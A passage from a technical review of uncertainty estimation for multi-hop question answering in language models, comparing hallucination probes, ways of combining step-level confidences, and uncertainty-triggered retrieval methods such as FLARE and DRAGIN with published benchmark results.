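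Liu, Tang and Tung trained their detector, BEATRICE, on 30,000 multi-hop questions, 10,000 each from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. A larger Qwen model labelled each answer right or wrong under three different sets of instructions, and they kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. A human check of 100 labels agreed with 98. BEATRICE uses four kinds of information:

- the hidden states at layer 17, which worked best on validation questions
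- statistics of the token probabilities, including entropy
- how much each layer contributes to the hidden state and to the chosen token
- attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones

They trained a separate small network on each of the 15 possible combinations of these and then merged the few that worked best together.

The table compares BEATRICE with several of the 23 detectors it was tested against. SAPLMA is an earlier probe that uses only hidden states. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment classifier to check the answer against ten further samples. In each cell, the first AUROC is for answers from memory, and the second is for answers the model gave when it had the datasets' supporting passages.

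| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE (trained) | 0.804 / 0.874 | 0.844 / 0.829 | 0.792 / 0.954 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 0.758 / 0.819 | 0.778 / 0.726 | 0.768 / 0.925 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.756 / 0.658 | 0.860 / 0.652 | 0.789 / 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.685 / 0.686 | 0.839 / 0.713 | 0.755 / 0.738 |
| EigenScore | 0.584 / 0.747 | 0.754 / 0.687 | 0.670 / 0.892 |
| Token entropy | 0.620 / 0.655 | 0.721 / 0.557 | 0.698 / 0.515 |

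When the model answers from memory, BEATRICE has little advantage over SelfCheckGPT, which had the higher AUROC on HotpotQA. The large gains come when the prompt contains documents. One likely reason is that a model can copy the same wrong name from a passage every time, so its samples agree. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) found a similar pattern on other datasets, where semantic entropy worked for errors caused by missing knowledge but generally failed when the answer contradicted or went beyond the supplied text.

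On a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, semantic entropy fell to 0.34 on the multi-hop questions without documents, while BEATRICE reached 0.94. For two thirds of the questions, all of Gemma's samples had the same meaning, often the same refusal or wrong answer. The labels count a refusal as wrong, so some of BEATRICE's score probably comes from recognising refusals, which a reader can do without a detector.

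Further tests by Liu, Tang and Tung suggest that a probe may rely largely on how hard the question is, which would be of little help in telling whether a particular answer is wrong. They trained an ordinary text classifier on the same labels, showing it the question and the answer but nothing from inside the model. On the three multi-hop datasets combined, its AUROC without documents was 0.831, compared with 0.839 for BEATRICE. BEATRICE also scored 0.831 when they retrained it without the features of the answer's tokens. However, combining the datasets exaggerates the effect. Qwen answered 14% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and more than 36% of the others, so a classifier can score higher simply by recognising the style of a MuSiQue question.

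Attention is useful mainly when documents are present, but BEATRICE's attention features favour answers that appear word for word in the passage, which is a weakness for multi-hop questions. When a wrong answer appeared there and these features changed the verdict, the change was correct only 11% of the time. The paragraph on Versus names both Gianni and Donatella, so attention features could support either name.

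In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) present an uncertainty head, a probe that judges each claim in a longer text separately. For each token, the probe takes the attention weights from every layer to the few preceding tokens, along with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer with about 10 million parameters then combines these into a probability that the claim is false. The probe adds about 5% to the running time.

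The head was trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B, which GPT-4o split into claims and labelled claim by claim. On new biographies, the head had a PR-AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the best method that needed no training. PR-AUC summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more of the false claims. Guessing would score 0.29, the share of claims that were false. None of the test sets were multi-hop; they contained requests for descriptions of people, cities, films and similar subjects.

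Neither experiment shows how well a probe can find the wrong step in a written-out multi-hop chain. Liu, Tang and Tung told their models to give only the final answer. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues came closer in *Reasoning with Confidence* (2025), training uncertainty heads to judge individual reasoning steps in mathematics, planning and general-knowledge questions. Heads with fewer than 10 million parameters matched or outperformed reward models (separate language models trained to grade reasoning) up to 810 times their size. However, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting a model to write out its reasoning makes the signs of hallucination harder to detect.

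### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

A probe that predicts only whether an answer is wrong does not indicate what to do about it. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes separating two causes of uncertainty. The first is insufficient knowledge, which occurs when a fact was rare in the model's training text, such as the name of the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club. The second is conflicting knowledge, where the training text supports several answers. For example, Chelsea is a famous club that has had many head coaches, all of whose names are strongly associated with it.

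Insufficiency measures how rarely the fact occurs in the training text, and conflict is the entropy of the different versions of the fact. Suppose the training text names Gianni as the founder of Versus 500 times and Donatella 500 times. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers, but the fact is common. If the text instead names Gianni twice and nobody else, the fact is rare but the entropy is 0, so entropy alone would indicate no problem.

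Dey and colleagues propose to train two probes that estimate insufficiency and conflict from the hidden states in a single pass through the model. High insufficiency would trigger a search. High conflict would make the model reason for longer, for example by listing Chelsea's coaches in order and choosing the latest. In a multi-hop chain, different hops could then get different remedies. But longer reasoning cannot produce the name of a coach the club appointed after the model's training ended, so some conflicts also need a search.

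The probes are only a proposal so far. The preliminary results come from using semantic entropy and another entropy-based score to trigger searches, with Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset. With semantic entropy, the system did 5.9% better than the model alone and 3.3% better than searching every time. This supports selective search, but it does not show that hidden states can distinguish the two causes.

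### Labels, new datasets and access

Another language model can supply the labels cheaply. Labelling the claims in 3,300 biographies cost Shelmanov and colleagues about $100 per model. The work must be repeated for each new model, though, because the labels describe that model's errors and the probe depends on its hidden states. Some attention-based scores need no labels. Hajji and colleagues build on one called RAUQ, which lowers a token's confidence score when the model attends little to the preceding token. They found that measuring attention to the supplied text instead was better at detecting answers that contradicted that text.

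A larger concern is that a probe may fail on questions unlike its training questions. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Artem Shelmanov says that a detector that uses hidden states "tends to memorize which topics it handles well". In his group's tests, a detector using attention and token probabilities scored 0.642 on validation biographies, and adding hidden states lowered this to 0.589. The version without hidden states still outperformed every untrained method on subjects outside its training data, scoring 0.49 against 0.37 on cities and 0.47 against 0.27 on films.

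In contrast, Liu, Tang and Tung found that hidden states were the strongest of their four kinds of information on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Their training questions covered many more topics than biographies do, which may explain the difference. Without documents, BEATRICE scored 0.924, 0.814 and 0.874 on three single-hop datasets absent from its training data, compared with 0.849, 0.771 and 0.765 for the text classifier. Internal activity is therefore more useful on new questions than the near tie on familiar ones suggests. However, semantic entropy, which needs no training, beat BEATRICE on the third dataset, TriviaQA, with a score of 0.917. Liu, Tang and Tung also did not test BEATRICE on a multi-hop dataset absent from its training data, so its performance on a new kind of chain is unknown.

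The published uncertainty heads are for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and many users rely on closed services that don't let them read hidden states. These users lose more when the model works with documents than when it doesn't. In Liu, Tang and Tung's comparison, the best method that needs only text was a version of SelfCheckGPT in both settings. Averaged over the three multi-hop datasets, it scored 0.80 when the model answered from memory, against 0.81 for BEATRICE. With passages from a real search engine, it scored 0.75 against 0.83, and it also needed ten extra answers to every question.

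## How are signals from several steps combined into one score?

A chain of reasoning steps produces several uncertainty signals, but a reader deciding whether to trust the final answer needs a single score. A system that can search between steps may use the separate signals instead. The simplest ways to combine the signals are to multiply the model's confidences in each step, average them, or keep only the lowest. Suppose a model answering the Versus question has a confidence of 0.6 that Gianni Versace was the founder and 0.9 that a gunman shot him. The product is 0.54, the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.60.

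### Product, mean and minimum

| Confidence in each step | Product | Mean | Minimum | Possible chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 |

The last column treats each confidence as the true probability that the step is right. The chance that every step is right is lowest if no two steps are ever wrong together, because the error rates then add up. It is highest if the other steps are wrong only when the step with the lowest confidence is wrong too.

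The product lies between these limits. It is exact if errors at different steps are independent, which Trivedi and colleagues assumed when they estimated how accuracy falls with the number of hops. The minimum equals the upper limit, so it is exact only if errors overlap as much as possible. The mean estimates the share of steps that are right, and in two of the three rows it is higher than the maximum possible chance that the whole chain is correct. The mean can still be useful for ranking answers.

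Chain length also affects the three scores differently. Adding two steps with confidence 0.9 to the first chain lowers the product from 0.54 to 0.44, raises the mean from 0.75 to 0.83, and leaves the minimum unchanged. A product therefore tends to flag long chains, while a mean, like perplexity, can hide a doubtful hop. The minimum avoids both problems, but a single badly measured step can determine it.

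Multiplying the steps' confidences counts the same doubt more than once when the steps depend on each other. Suppose the model writes "Gianni Versace founded Versus" and then "so the founder was Gianni Versace", with a confidence of 0.6 each time. The product is 0.36, but the chance that both sentences are right is 0.6, because they state the same fact. Multiplying would be correct if the second confidence were the probability that the second sentence is right given that the first is right, which is 1 here.

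### How closely the hops are linked

Uncertainty at one hop tends to come with uncertainty at the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRU*, had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write out each hop while answering 100 questions from DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult research questions intended for systems that can search the web. They measured a hop's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, first in context, with the question and earlier hops included, and then in isolation, without them.

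Across 839 pairs of adjacent hops, the in-context uncertainty of one hop had a correlation of 0.456 with that of the next. The earlier hop's isolated uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.048 with the next hop's in-context uncertainty. Scoring each hop as a separate statement therefore misses most of the link between adjacent hops' uncertainties.

Much of the 0.456 correlation comes from differences between whole responses, because the model is uncertain throughout on some questions. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each response's average uncertainty, the correlation fell to 0.171, and for hops three or more apart it was indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction itself lowers the correlation in short chains, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. These correlations are between uncertainty scores, and the errors may be more or less closely linked. But if a hard question raises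 the uncertainty of every hop, multiplying the hops' confidences counts that difficulty several times.

### Averages over a search agent's steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, compared several averages on the same multi-hop answers. They used ReAct, a framework in which a language model works in rounds. In each round it writes a thought, issues a command such as a Wikipedia search, and reads the result. The uncertainty U of a round comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in the thought and the command. SAUP combines N rounds with a weighted root mean square:

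score = √[(1/N) Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)²]

Squaring the uncertainties before averaging them gives high values more influence. With equal weights, two rounds with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5 have a root mean square of 0.36, an arithmetic mean of 0.30 and a geometric mean of 0.22.

The weight W should be larger when the agent has gone off course. A small language model helps estimate this by measuring the distance between the question and what the agent has thought, done and found, and the distance between the agent's command and the result. These distances can serve as weights directly. The full method instead feeds them into a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a series of measurements, to estimate whether the agent is on the correct path, moderately off it or far off it. Training this model requires hand-labelled examples.

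The table gives AUROCs for 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Human evaluators and ChatGPT judged whether the final answers were correct.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.772 |
| Arithmetic mean of all steps | 0.695 | 0.676 | 0.781 |
| Geometric mean | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.785 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.782 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
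| Distances as weights | 0.762 | 0.726 | 0.773 |
| Learned weights (full SAUP) | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.778 |

Every method that included the earlier steps did better than using the last step alone, by a large margin for the two Llama models and a small one for GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't show whether one very doubtful step should dominate the score. The geometric mean and the root mean square both did better than the arithmetic mean, although the geometric mean gives a single high value less influence than the arithmetic mean does and the root mean square gives it more.

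Learned weights helped the Llama models but not GPT-4o, for which simply giving later steps more weight worked better. The learned weights made a much larger difference on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions do not state which facts are needed. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.554 for the last step, 0.584 for the unweighted root mean square and 0.787 for the full method. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) object in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* that SAUP needs labels from the same kind of questions as the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the hand labelling is costly and may not carry over to more complex settings.

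### Weighting the important words

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, give more weight to important words, as SAR does, but they have the model itself choose them:

1. The model answers the question in numbered steps.
2. It extracts the keywords from each step. A step may have none.
3. It rates how important each keyword was for reaching the final answer, from 1 to 10.
4. The method looks up the probability the model gave each keyword when writing it, and averages these probabilities using the ratings as weights.

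The formula for the last step is

confidence = Σ (importance × probability) ÷ Σ importance

Suppose the keywords in the Versus chain are "Gianni Versace", with probability 0.55 and importance 10; "shot", with probability 0.95 and importance 9; and "fashion", with probability 0.90 and importance 2. The average probability weighted by importance is 0.75, compared with 0.80 if all three count equally. Weighting gives the doubt about the founder more influence, but the score is still a mean, so the high probability of "shot" in the second hop partly offsets that doubt.

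A keyword can consist of several tokens, whose probabilities also have to be combined. Taking the lowest one worked best on 2WikiMultihopQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.700 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.644 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.568 and 0.583 when using only the lowest token probability in the final answer. With Llama 2 13B, the AUROC rose from 0.513 to 0.681 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 0.565 to 0.672 on HotpotQA. The final answer's own probabilities were thus only slightly better than chance, and most of the usable signal was in the earlier steps.

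Zhang and Zhang also tried adding the reasoning steps or keywords to the P(True) prompt, but this helped less. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.631 on HotpotQA and from 0.536 to 0.578 on 2WikiMultihopQA. This may be because a model tends to rate a reasoning chain it has just written as correct.

### A separate confidence for each fact

Another approach is to have the model write its steps as separate facts, which are easier to score. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) ask the model for each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Versus, founder, Gianni Versace), and then for the answer. They get a confidence for each triplet in several ways, such as having the model state a number next to it, or sampling ten responses and counting how many contain it.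 The score for the chain is the lowest confidence among its triplets, because the reasoning is valid only if every fact is right. Using the mean instead gave slightly worse results.

They aimed to find answers that are right for the wrong reasons. An earlier analysis had found this problem in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA, a Japanese multi-hop dataset. Unlike the label in the experiments above, the label here marks correct answers with at least one wrong triplet. A detector of wrong answers should not flag these answers. GPT-4.1 compared the triplets with the dataset's reference facts, and its judgments agreed with a human check 93% to 95% of the time.

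| AUROC on 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer, from ten samples | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| One stated confidence for the whole chain | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Lowest stated confidence in a triplet | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Lowest confidence in a triplet, from ten samples | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Scoring individual facts clearly helps with this task. When either GPT model states one confidence for the whole chain, detection is close to chance, but asking for its confidence in each fact improves detection somewhat. Sampling improves it more but requires ten responses. With sampling on JEMHopQA, the lowest triplet confidence similarly did better than confidence in the answer, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.84 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. With stated confidence, however, scoring facts separately barely helped Phi-4,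 a smaller model (0.62 against 0.61).

Asking the model for its confidence in each fact can also make its stated confidence in the final answer better calibrated, even without a formula to combine the numbers. On JEMHopQA, adding these requests lowered the expected calibration error of the final answer from 0.326 to 0.240 for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 0.014 for GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4. In a preliminary test on 120 questions, confidences that the model gave in a separate message were less useful than those it wrote alongside the facts.

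Ishii and colleagues also examined 90 of the wrong triplets that agreement scores miss because all ten samples agreed. About half contained a date or number close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and in 38% the model confused similar names or things of the same kind.

### Ranking each token against its neighbours

The methods above compare uncertainty values directly, even when they come from different parts of a response. This can be misleading, because earlier text changes how confident a model is in the same later answer, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed by substituting different first-hop answers. Their method, Local Relative Uncertainty (LoRU), instead looks for tokens that are uncertain by the standards of the text just before them. A token's rank is the share of the previous 20 tokens with lower uncertainty, and ties count half:

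rank = (number lower + ½ × number equal) ÷ 20

If 17 of the 20 are lower, 2 are equal and 1 is higher, the rank is 0.9. The comparison is local because the correlation between two tokens' entropies fades within a few positions.

The ranks determine which parts of the response count, but the score itself still uses the original uncertainty values. LoRU has three aggregation rules:

- ScanTop finds the five consecutive tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainty.
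- PartitionTop divides the response into blocks of 20 tokens, selects the highest-ranked token in each block, and averages the uncertainty of the selected tokens.
- WeightedAgg keeps all the tokens but weights each sentence by the average rank of its tokens. For this rule, it ranks them against the 20 tokens before the sentence.

ScanTop resembles the minimum because one doubtful passage determines the score, while WeightedAgg is closer to a mean. PartitionTop draws on every part of the response. All three need token-level uncertainty, but none requires training or another run of the model. ScanTop and PartitionTop ignore the first 20 tokens because those tokens have no rank. If a chain begins "The founder of Versus was Gianni Versace", its bridge entity therefore has no effect on either score.

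Zhang and colleagues added these rules to five existing scores. One is the plain average of the negative log-probabilities. Another, TokUR, measures how much a token's prediction changes after small random changes to the model's weights. The other three track uncertainty from step to step. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, on 458 four-hop MuSiQue questions, 316 DeepSearchQA questions and 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models had no documents, and a program checked whether the final answer matched the reference.

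The best LoRU rule raised the AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings, where a setting is one combination of model, dataset and original score. The average relative gain was 5.5%. These figures overstate what a user could expect, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best of two or three rules for each setting after seeing the results. If every rule were equally likely to raise or lower the AUROC, and the rules were independent, at least one would raise it in about 80% of settings. The rules probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the share expected by chance, but 76.9% is still weak evidence that the rules help. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and do not present it as the performance of a fixed method.

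The results also differ greatly between factual questions and mathematics. The ranges below include the original scores and all the LoRU versions.

| | Settings | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, four hops | 15 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| DeepSearchQA | 15 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| AIME, three years tested separately | 35 | 0.31 to 0.91 |

All the AUROCs above 0.8 come from AIME, which makes up more than half of the settings. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores can vary widely by chance. On four-hop questions, no version was much better than guessing.

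PartitionTop has the strongest evidence of a real effect on multi-hop questions, since it raised the AUROC in 14 of the 15 MuSiQue settings. But none of the improved AUROCs exceeded 0.56. ScanTop produced the largest change of any rule, raising TokUR's AUROC from 0.377 to 0.546 with the larger Qwen model. Random guessing gives 0.5, so TokUR went from worse than guessing to only slightly better.

Further tests cast doubt on local ranking as a general remedy. Mean token entropy over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.619 across the three benchmarks. ScanTop reduced this to 0.539, the same AUROC as choosing five consecutive tokens at random. Ranking tokens against all the preceding text worked better than ScanTop, at 0.593. With TokUR, ScanTop reached 0.566, compared with 0.548 for a random choice and 0.592 for the original TokUR score, but these differences could be due to chance.

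One reason may be that ranks only weakly distinguish the tokens that matter. Zhang and colleagues found where a model first named the correct answer to a hop in the MuSiQue responses. The first token of that answer had 1.8 to 3.4 times the response's median entropy, depending on the model. But its average rank was only 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 would mean it was no more uncertain than its neighbours. Much of the surrounding text was evidently uncertain too, perhaps because a sentence can be phrased in many ways.

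### Checking whether the steps support the answer

A chain of reasoning can consist of confident statements that do not lead to its conclusion. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a confidence score with a check of the reasoning. First, a probe estimates the probability that the conclusion is right from the hidden states of the whole response, with the conclusion's tokens marked. Then a second, larger language model checks whether the supplied documents support each step, whether the step follows from earlier ones, and whether it helps to justify the conclusion.

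ChainUQ uses these judgments, together with token probabilities and other features, to adjust the first estimate:

adjusted confidence = α × (estimate using the steps) + (1 − α) × (estimate from hidden states alone)

ChainUQ uses labelled answers to learn a weight α that varies with the level of confidence, so the steps count for more at levels where they have proved informative. A final correction brings the combined score closer to the observed share of correct answers.

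With Llama 3.1 8B, ChainUQ's AUROC was 0.759 on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, and 0.625 on MuSiQue. Mean token entropy scored 0.513 and 0.497, so the training helped. But the best competing probes, which do not check the steps, scored almost the same as ChainUQ, at 0.749 and 0.624.

The step judgments made more difference to calibration. On HotpotQA, they lowered the expected calibration error to 0.011, compared with 0.020 for a standard correction that uses only the first estimate. On MuSiQue, the standard correction was slightly better, at 0.017 compared with 0.020. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improved from 0.157 to 0.049 on HotpotQA and from 0.224 to 0.159 on MuSiQue.

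Part of these improvements may come from the judge's outputs being consistent with each other, because the judging stage also decides which final answers count as correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted score inherits the judge's mistakes and biases. The score also no longer depends only on the answering model's own uncertainty, since it uses a judge with 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the model being checked.

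### Changing the chain to see whether the answer survives

When a model searches as it reasons, a small change in a query can bring back different documents and lead to a different answer. Scores computed from one finished chain do not show how easily this could happen. Soudani and colleagues test it directly with Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), which doesn't assign scores to individual steps at all:

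1. The system answers the question normally, and R2C keeps the answer and the chain.
2. R2C picks one of three changes at random. It can rephrase a search query, insert a thought that dismisses the documents found so far as unhelpful and searches again, or have the model check its final answer against a summary of the documents.
3. The system continues from the changed step until it reaches an answer. For the first two changes, R2C chooses the step at random.
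4. R2C repeats this, ten times in the main experiments. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

If the system still answers "shot" in seven of ten changed chains, the confidence is 0.7.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five systems that combine reasoning with search, all using the small model Qwen2.5 7B. They took 500 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Averaging the published AUROCs over the five systems gives:

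| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| R2C | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| P(True) | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| Agreement after restarting from a random step, without other changes | 0.742 | 0.763 |
| Agreement after starting again from the question | 0.716 | 0.733 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.585 | 0.552 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.524 | 0.498 |

Restarting from a random step is the most informative comparison, because it differs from R2C mainly in that it does not change the queries and thoughts. R2C's changes to them add 0.067 on HotpotQA and 0.042 on MuSiQue. They also lead the systems to more evidence. R2C retrieved an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for the other methods, when the study's single-hop questions are included. Entropy did poorly, probably because a model can be confident in what it reads even when a slightly different search would have returned something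 else.

R2C was not always the best method. With Self-Ask, a system that breaks a question into follow-up questions, R2C had an AUROC of 0.758 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.813 for just rewriting the text after the last search. R2C also takes a lot of computation because each changed chain may need several new searches, though about three chains were enough to match what the other methods achieved with ten.

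The confidence scores can also help choose between answers from different systems. When all five systems answered the same question, Soudani and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning, added up their R2C scores and chose the group with the highest total. This gave the right answer to 50.2% of HotpotQA questions and 22.6% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 41.4% and 16.6% for the best single system. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one system gave one would have raised the figures to 57.2% and 30.0%.

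## How does uncertainty at one step decide whether to search for evidence?

In adaptive retrieval, a system checks an uncertainty signal at each step of the model's reasoning and searches for documents only when the signal is high. The rule for when to search, called the trigger, is usually a threshold on the signal.

Searching at every step would be simpler, but documents can mislead a model as well as inform it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a search is useful when it removes more uncertainty than irrelevant, insufficient or conflicting documents add. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, express the choice in terms of probabilities. A system should search if

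P(search finds the right passages) × P(model answers correctly with them) > P(model answers correctly from memory)

If the first two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.48. Assuming the model always fails when the search returns the wrong passages, searching helps when the model has less than a 48% chance of answering correctly from memory. These probabilities are unknown for a new question, so the uncertainty signal serves as an estimate of the model's chance of answering from memory, but it contains no information about whether searching would lead to a correct answer. Even a perfect signal would trigger some useless searches, because the collection may not contain the answer.

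Deciding what to search for is also harder with multi-hop questions, because they often do not include the bridge entity's name. A system that searches after the model has generated the name "Gianni Versace" can include it in the query.

### Checking each sentence before keeping it

Jiang and colleagues built FLARE, an early adaptive system, in 2023. It has the model draft a sentence and then decides whether to keep it. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the thresholds are the ones they used on 2WikiMultihopQA:

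1. FLARE searches Wikipedia with the question itself, and the model uses the two best matches to write its first sentence. Suppose this is "The founder of Versus was Gianni Versace."
2. The model drafts the next sentence without documents. Suppose it writes "Gianni Versace died of cancer in 1997", with a probability of 0.30 for "cancer", 0.70 for "1997" and more than 0.80 for everything else.
3. FLARE keeps a draft only if every token has a probability of at least 0.8. This one fails, which triggers a search.
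4. FLARE deletes the tokens with a probability below 0.4 and uses the rest as the query. "Cancer" goes and "1997" stays, leaving "Gianni Versace died of in 1997".
5. The search finds his biography, and the model rewrites the sentence to say that someone shot him outside his Miami Beach mansion.
6. The model drafts the following sentence without documents, and the process repeats until it reaches an answer.

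The decision to search depends on the lowest token probability in the sentence, so a needless search can occur when the model splits probability between two correct words, such as "shot" and "murdered".

Deleting the doubtful tokens keeps the model's guess out of the query. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and a search for that sentence could return misleading pages. They also had a second model turn the doubtful phrase into a question, such as which university Biden attended. Deleting tokens and generating questions worked about equally well on the tasks where the researchers compared them.

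The table shows how often GPT-3.5's answer exactly matched the reference on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.

| When the system searches, and with what query | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% |
| Once, with the question | 39.4% |
| At every sentence, with the previous sentence | 39.0% |
| Every 16 tokens, with those tokens | 43.2% |
| At each sub-question, after hand-written examples of splitting a question | 47.8% |
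| At every sentence, with a draft of the next sentence | 48.8% |
| FLARE | 51.0% |

Most of FLARE's advantage comes from its queries. When searching at every sentence, using a draft of the next sentence as the query scored almost ten points higher than using the previous sentence, probably because the next sentence is often about a different person or fact. Deleting uncertain tokens from the draft added another 2.2 points, or 11 questions.

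The trigger mainly reduced the number of searches. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once about 60% of sentences triggered a search, though searching more often did little harm. But on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions, accuracy fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search. Searching just once, with the question as the query, also lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%.

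Jiang and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 request searches by writing a command in its text. It wrote too few commands, so they raised the probability of the bracket that opens one. This version reached only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Token probabilities were a better trigger than the model's requests, although GPT-3.5 had not been trained to request searches.

### Weighing doubt by how much depends on it

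FLARE reacts to any improbable token, even one that has no bearing on the answer. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, multiply a token's entropy by two other quantities:

score(tᵢ) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

DRAGIN scores each token by multiplying three factors, H, a and s. H is the token entropy. a is the largest attention weight from any later token to this one in the last layer, so it estimates how much the later text depends on the token. s is 0 for common function words such as "of" and 1 for everything else. DRAGIN searches for evidence if any token's score exceeds a threshold.

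Suppose the model names the founder of Versus with an entropy of 1.0, and a later token gives that name an attention weight of 0.7. The name's score is the product of the two, 0.7. An adjective with the same entropy but a largest attention weight of 0.1 scores 0.1, and a preposition scores 0. With a threshold of 0.6, which Su and colleagues used for Llama 2 13B on 2WikiMultihopQA, only the name triggers a search. Weighting entropy by attention suits multi-hop questions because later steps should draw heavily on the bridge entity.

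The score depends on later tokens, so the model has to write past a token before DRAGIN can score it. DRAGIN then cuts the text just before the token that triggered the search. It builds the query from the 25 or 35 earlier tokens, anywhere in the question or the reasoning, that received the most attention at that point, and keeps them in their original order. It then gives the model three retrieved passages and has it continue from the cut.

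In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the model had to say how many seats were in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. It correctly named the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but gave a capacity of 4,250. DRAGIN triggered a search at that number with the query "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity". The first passage gave 3,677 seats, and the model corrected its answer. FLARE instead triggered a search at the first sentence, where several tokens had low probabilities, and deleted "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" from the query. This removed most of the bridge entity's name, and the search returned an irrelevant passage.

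Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN on 1,000 questions from each dataset, using their own version of FLARE. Each cell gives the exact match percentage on 2WikiMultihopQA, then on HotpotQA.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.6 / 18.4 | 18.7 / 22.3 | 14.6 / 22.8 |
| One search with the question | 16.9 / 16.4 | 24.5 / 26.3 | 17.0 / 25.4 |
| Search at every sentence | 18.9 / 21.4 | 27.0 / 26.7 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
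| FLARE | 14.3 / 14.9 | 22.4 / 18.0 | 15.7 / 9.2 |
| DRAGIN | 22.0 / 23.2 | 30.4 / 31.4 | 25.2 / 28.8 |

DRAGIN had the highest score in all six comparisons and made 16% to 44% fewer searches than the system that searched at every sentence. FLARE made the fewest searches but did worse than no search at all in four of the six. (One of those four is uncertain. The published results without search on 2WikiMultihopQA are identical for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, even in the decimals of the F1 score, so one of them may be a copying error.)

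Further tests separate the effect of when a system searches from the effect of what it searches for. On HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B, FLARE scored 18.0% with its own timing and queries. Replacing its timing with DRAGIN's raised the score to 26.2%, and replacing its queries as well raised it to 31.4%. With Vicuna, the three scores were 9.2%, 22.5% and 28.8%. Timing therefore accounted for more than half of the difference between the two systems with both models.

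The timing results were less impressive on IIRC, a reading comprehension dataset whose questions need information beyond the supplied paragraph. Su and colleagues had every system use the last complete sentence as its query, so that only the timing of searches varied. With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7%, compared with 17.1% for searching at every sentence and 12.8% for FLARE's timing. A single search using the question had scored higher than all three, at 19.6%.

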